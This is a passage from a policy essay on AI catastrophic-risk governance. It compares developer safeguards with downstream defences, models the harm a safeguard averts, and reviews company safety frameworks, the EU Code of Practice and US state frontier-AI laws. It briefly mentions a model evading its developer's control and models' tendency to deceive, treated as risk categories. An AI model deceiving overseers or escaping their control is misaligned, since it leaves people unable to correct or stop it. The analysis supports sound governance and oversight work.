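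The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that a model writing a persuasive email has no information about whether it is for marketing or fraud, while an email provider can see that a new account has sent the same message to 50,000 strangers. They also expect organisations to adopt AI over decades, which would leave time to build defences. That is plausible for hospitals and ministries, but an extortion gang needs no procurement process and can adopt a new model in an afternoon.

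*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), by Jamie Bernardi and colleagues, argues that restricting a dangerous ability works while few developers can build it. As falling costs let more developers build it, restriction becomes harder, and society needs ways to avoid harmful uses, defend against them and repair the damage.

Some of the evidence for the downstream view also supports duties on developers. The Knight essay describes how long conversations can weaken a chatbot's safety training so much that some users have come to harm. It compares this to cars, whose makers have to allow for "ordinary abuse" by drivers even where the rules forbid it. Carmakers should therefore study how people really drive and then change the car. Although the context determines the harm, the developer may still be able to prevent it more easily than anyone else.

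### How much time does a safeguard buy?

Much of the disagreement comes down to two lengths of time: how long it takes before anyone can download an equally capable model without safeguards, and how long defenders need to prepare. A safeguard on the leading model prevents harm only until the first of these periods ends, and it is no longer needed once the second ends. So:

**harm prevented = monthly harm × the shorter of the two periods**

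Suppose a new hacking skill does $2 million of harm a month until defenders adapt, and downloadable models catch up after six months:

| Time defenders need | Harm without the safeguard | Harm the safeguard prevents |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $6 million | $6 million (all of it) |
| 9 months | $18 million | $12 million (two thirds) |
| 5 years | $120 million | $12 million (a tenth) |

The best downloadable models are currently some months behind the best closed ones, though Axios reported in 2026 that Chinese downloadable models were closing the gap. That delay gives a well-run organisation time to repair software flaws, but it is much shorter than the years needed to build vaccine factories or retrain office workers. Safeguards on models are therefore better suited to many cyber risks, provided defenders use the time, and downstream measures are better suited to a gradual loss of control.

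The biological path needs both delay and preparation. A six-month delay is too short for a country to complete a five-year preparation programme, but each month without a pandemic is worth a great deal. Screening DNA orders helps because it works whichever AI model the customer used.

How far downloadable models lag behind closed ones is uncertain for the skills that matter most. Comparisons usually rely on general benchmarks, and a model that is a year behind in mathematics might be only weeks behind in virology. The calculation also assumes that defenders start work on the first day of that lag. If nobody tells them about the danger, they may not start until the unguarded model appears, in which case the safeguard only delays the harm.

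### What companies promise

Many developers have published policies, called frameworks, on how they will manage catastrophic risks. Most are built around capability thresholds. One of the people who developed the idea with METR in 2023 says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the first goal was to make companies work urgently on safeguards. If a company had promised not to train a model with a certain ability until certain protections were ready, it would have a strong reason to prepare them.

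A threshold can be quite precise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one for AI that automates AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The company also counts the threshold as met if it observes or expects progress at twice the normal rate, plausibly because of automation. At that rate, one year brings two years' progress, so if training normally becomes nine times as effective in a year, it would become 81 times as effective (9 × 9). In a securities filing in November 2026, Anthropic said it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

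Jackson and colleagues found that most thresholds cover only the model's abilities, not the attackers or the targets' defences. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues rated the frameworks of twelve companies from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion was whether the company monitors changes in risk outside the model, such as attackers' abilities, and ten of the twelve scored 10% or less on it.

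The other two companies did only somewhat better. Meta scored 25% for acknowledging that money may become less of an obstacle to misuse. Google DeepMind scored 50% for considering "model independent information", but the example Stelling and colleagues quote is the company's own progress in speeding up AI research, which gives no information about attackers or hospitals.

The overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Several of the gaps would matter to anyone who wanted to draw a causal path:

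- No company expressed the risk it would accept as a combination of probability and severity.
- Nine of the twelve scored zero on looking for kinds of risk that nobody has identified yet, and the others scored at most 10%.
- Only xAI published a step-by-step risk model, for the design of a biological or chemical weapon with AI.

A company that adopted the best existing commitment on each criterion would score 54%, so most companies could improve a great deal by copying one another.

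These scores measure what companies have written down, so a careless company with a good document would score better than a careful one with a thin document. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI promised to share test results and then released its Grok 4 model without a model card. They work for SaferAI, which also developed the scoring method and helped to write the framework of G42, which ranked third. These ties cast less doubt on their finding about outside conditions, because they publish the passages behind each score.

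The rating also covers an older version of Anthropic's policy, which the company rewrote in February 2026. Anthropic now gives somewhat more attention to the world outside the model. For new kinds of biological weapon, it plans to identify the most worrying paths, work out how governments could detect and respond to them early, and share this with policymakers. That would help defenders start on the first day. The strength of the security it needs also depends on which attackers are most plausible. The policy's thresholds still mainly describe what models can do.

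### What if a rival releases a comparable model?

Several companies consider what rivals do when they judge their own risk. According to Stelling and colleagues, Meta's threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely enable" a dangerous scenario, so Meta's model could stay below the threshold if a rival's model were equally dangerous. In 2025, Google DeepMind added a clause that lets it consider how much risk its model adds to the risk from competitors' models. OpenAI's framework has a similar provision. Anthropic's older policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer went ahead without equivalent ones, on the grounds that Anthropic's contribution to the risk would then be small.

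Anthropic's current policy separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It no longer promises to meet the industry-wide standard by itself. An appendix sets out what it will do in three situations, the first two of which concern models that cross the threshold for automated AI research:

| Situation | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it has a significant lead |
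| Every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety | Match or exceed their overall level of protection, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The table doesn't cover a rival that has a comparable model and weak safeguards, the case that worries people most. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" a pause in cases outside the table, but it doesn't commit to one. If it goes ahead partly because rivals pose similar risks, and it considers the industry's overall risk high, it must publish an analysis of its competitors, the benefits of continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and seek regulation. When the argument about rivals plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and a separate oversight body, the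 Long-Term Benefit Trust, must approve it. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that these requirements let the company signal that the industry's risk is unacceptably high while still going ahead.

Anthropic's reason, as in the race between A and B, is that a developer that holds back alone barely reduces the danger. But as with the replacement test, every company can use this reasoning at once. Suppose one model without safeguards creates $100 million of expected harm, and each further one adds only $5 million because criminals already have what they need. Each of five developers can truthfully say its own model adds only $5 million, given the other four, yet together they are responsible for $120 million.

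Publishing the analysis and requiring the board's approval make the argument harder to abuse. They don't remove the problem, because Anthropic itself judges how far ahead it is and how careful its rivals are.

A company can also do more than it has promised. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November Amodei announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models, so that safety measures could keep up. But a company can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes.

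### What the laws require

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers whose general-purpose models pose "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale risks from the most capable models. A developer can show compliance by signing a Code of Practice and giving the EU's AI Office a framework that meets the Code's criteria. A March 2025 draft of the Code, which Chin quotes, defined risk modelling as a structured process for specifying the pathways by which a model's systemic risk might materialise. The final Code, published that July, requires signatories to model each systemic risk they identify.

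The Code names four risks that every signatory has to consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Its list of risk sources includes a model's abilities, its tendencies (such as a tendency to deceive) and the conditions around it (such as the number of users and the balance between attack and defence). Developers who follow the list have to consider hospitals' defences as well as the model's scores on hacking tests. But they have no power to improve those defences, and the Code puts no duty on the hospitals.

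Three American states have laws on the most capable models: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. They mainly require large developers to publish a framework, follow it and report serious incidents. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists what an Illinois framework must cover, including risk assessment, safeguards, cybersecurity and risks from a company's internal use of its models. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) explains that Illinois is also the first state to require independent safety audits.

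The penalties are small compared with the harms. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and that only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. In the biological example, filters that cost $5 million prevented $45 million of harm. A developer that considered only money would choose a $1 million fine over the filters, although bad publicity and the risk of repeated fines might change that choice.

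A developer that can be fined for breaking its own framework also has a reason to promise less. Stelling and colleagues found many phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", and it is hard to break a promise to consider something. The Illinois audits, which begin in 2028, should at least make it easier to check whether developers keep the promises they do make.

### Harm through another person's act

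In most of the paths, somebody other than the developer does the damage. The state laws cover this by defining catastrophic risk to include harm that a developer materially contributes to. California's definition, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly, is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's activities "will materially contribute to" the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to property damage of more than $1 billion. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also uses the phrase "will materially contribute to".

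A contribution can be material without being the only cause, so a terrorist's decision to attack doesn't rule out a material contribution by the developer. The wording also works better than the but-for test in the case of the two campers, since each contributed materially to the loss of the cabin.

California makes an exception for information that anyone can already find in a similar form, but only if the source isn't another general-purpose AI model. A developer can therefore point to a textbook, but it can't make the worst use of the replacement test, which is to excuse its chatbot's advice by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same advice.

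New York's RAISE Act originally set a stricter test. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the act would have counted a harm only if it was a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. If another person inflicted the harm, the act also required that the developer's conduct was a substantial factor and that reasonable precautions could have prevented the harm. A developer could have argued that any particular attack by one of its millions of users was improbable. New York has since amended the act, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the Illinois definitions closely match those of California and the amended New York law. So the three states seem to have settled on roughly California's approach.

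### Paths the laws leave uncovered

The rest of California's definition is much narrower. Under the statute, the deaths or damage must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evades the control of its developer or user. The Future of Privacy Forum's summary lists mass casualties, help with weapons, autonomous crime and loss of control as if any one of them were enough to meet the definition.

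Applied to the six cases, with the American column following California's text, the rules cover the following:

| Case | EU Code of Practice | State laws |
|---|---|---|
| Biological attack | Covered | Covered, if the model gives expert-level help |
| Cyberattack | Covered | Only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight |
| Sudden loss of control | Covered | Covered, if the model evades control |
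| Gradual loss of control | Not clearly among the four named risks | Not covered |
| Energy use | Not among the four | Not covered |
| Rivalry between states | Not among the four | Not covered |

Ordinary ransomware falls outside the state laws for two reasons. When a gang directs each step, that human oversight takes the attack out of the definition, and the damage is also far too small. The $62 million in the example is only about a sixteenth of the $1 billion threshold, and it comes from more than 150 separate attacks. Harms that build up slowly, such as flooding from emissions or people's loss of influence through hiring decisions, are also hard to fit under the words "single incident" because no one day's emissions or single hiring decision causes them.

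The EU's rules go a little further. Signatories have to look for systemic risks beyond the four, and the AI Act requires developers to document how much energy a model uses. This documentation is a first step, but it doesn't oblige anyone to build renewable power.

Laws on AI models can reasonably leave out these paths if other laws cover them. A gas turbine permit controls fumes better than a developer's safety framework does, and no state legislature can settle a dispute between China and the United States. Legal coverage is weaker in the middle of the path, where a hospital or a grid company connects a model to its own systems. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, Illinois reserves the regulation of AI to the state, so a city there might not be able to make its own rules for such connections.

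For this middle part, the Knight First Amendment Institute's essay proposes that policymakers first map the technical and organisational causes of a particular harm. Organisations that deploy AI would then assess their own uses of it, without having to judge risks to society as a whole. Outside experts would help decide where to intervene, and governments and companies would pay for shared tools.

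Shared tools could change who the least-cost avoider is. The essay points to the fight against child sexual abuse material, where companies and other institutions share infrastructure so that each doesn't have to build its own. Suppose the ransomware targets that spend $6 million are 1,000 small organisations spending $6,000 each. Many won't have the money or anyone who knows what to buy. If one public service could do the same repairs for all of them for $2 million, it would be the cheapest barrier on that path. Neither the EU Code nor the three state laws require anyone to set one up.
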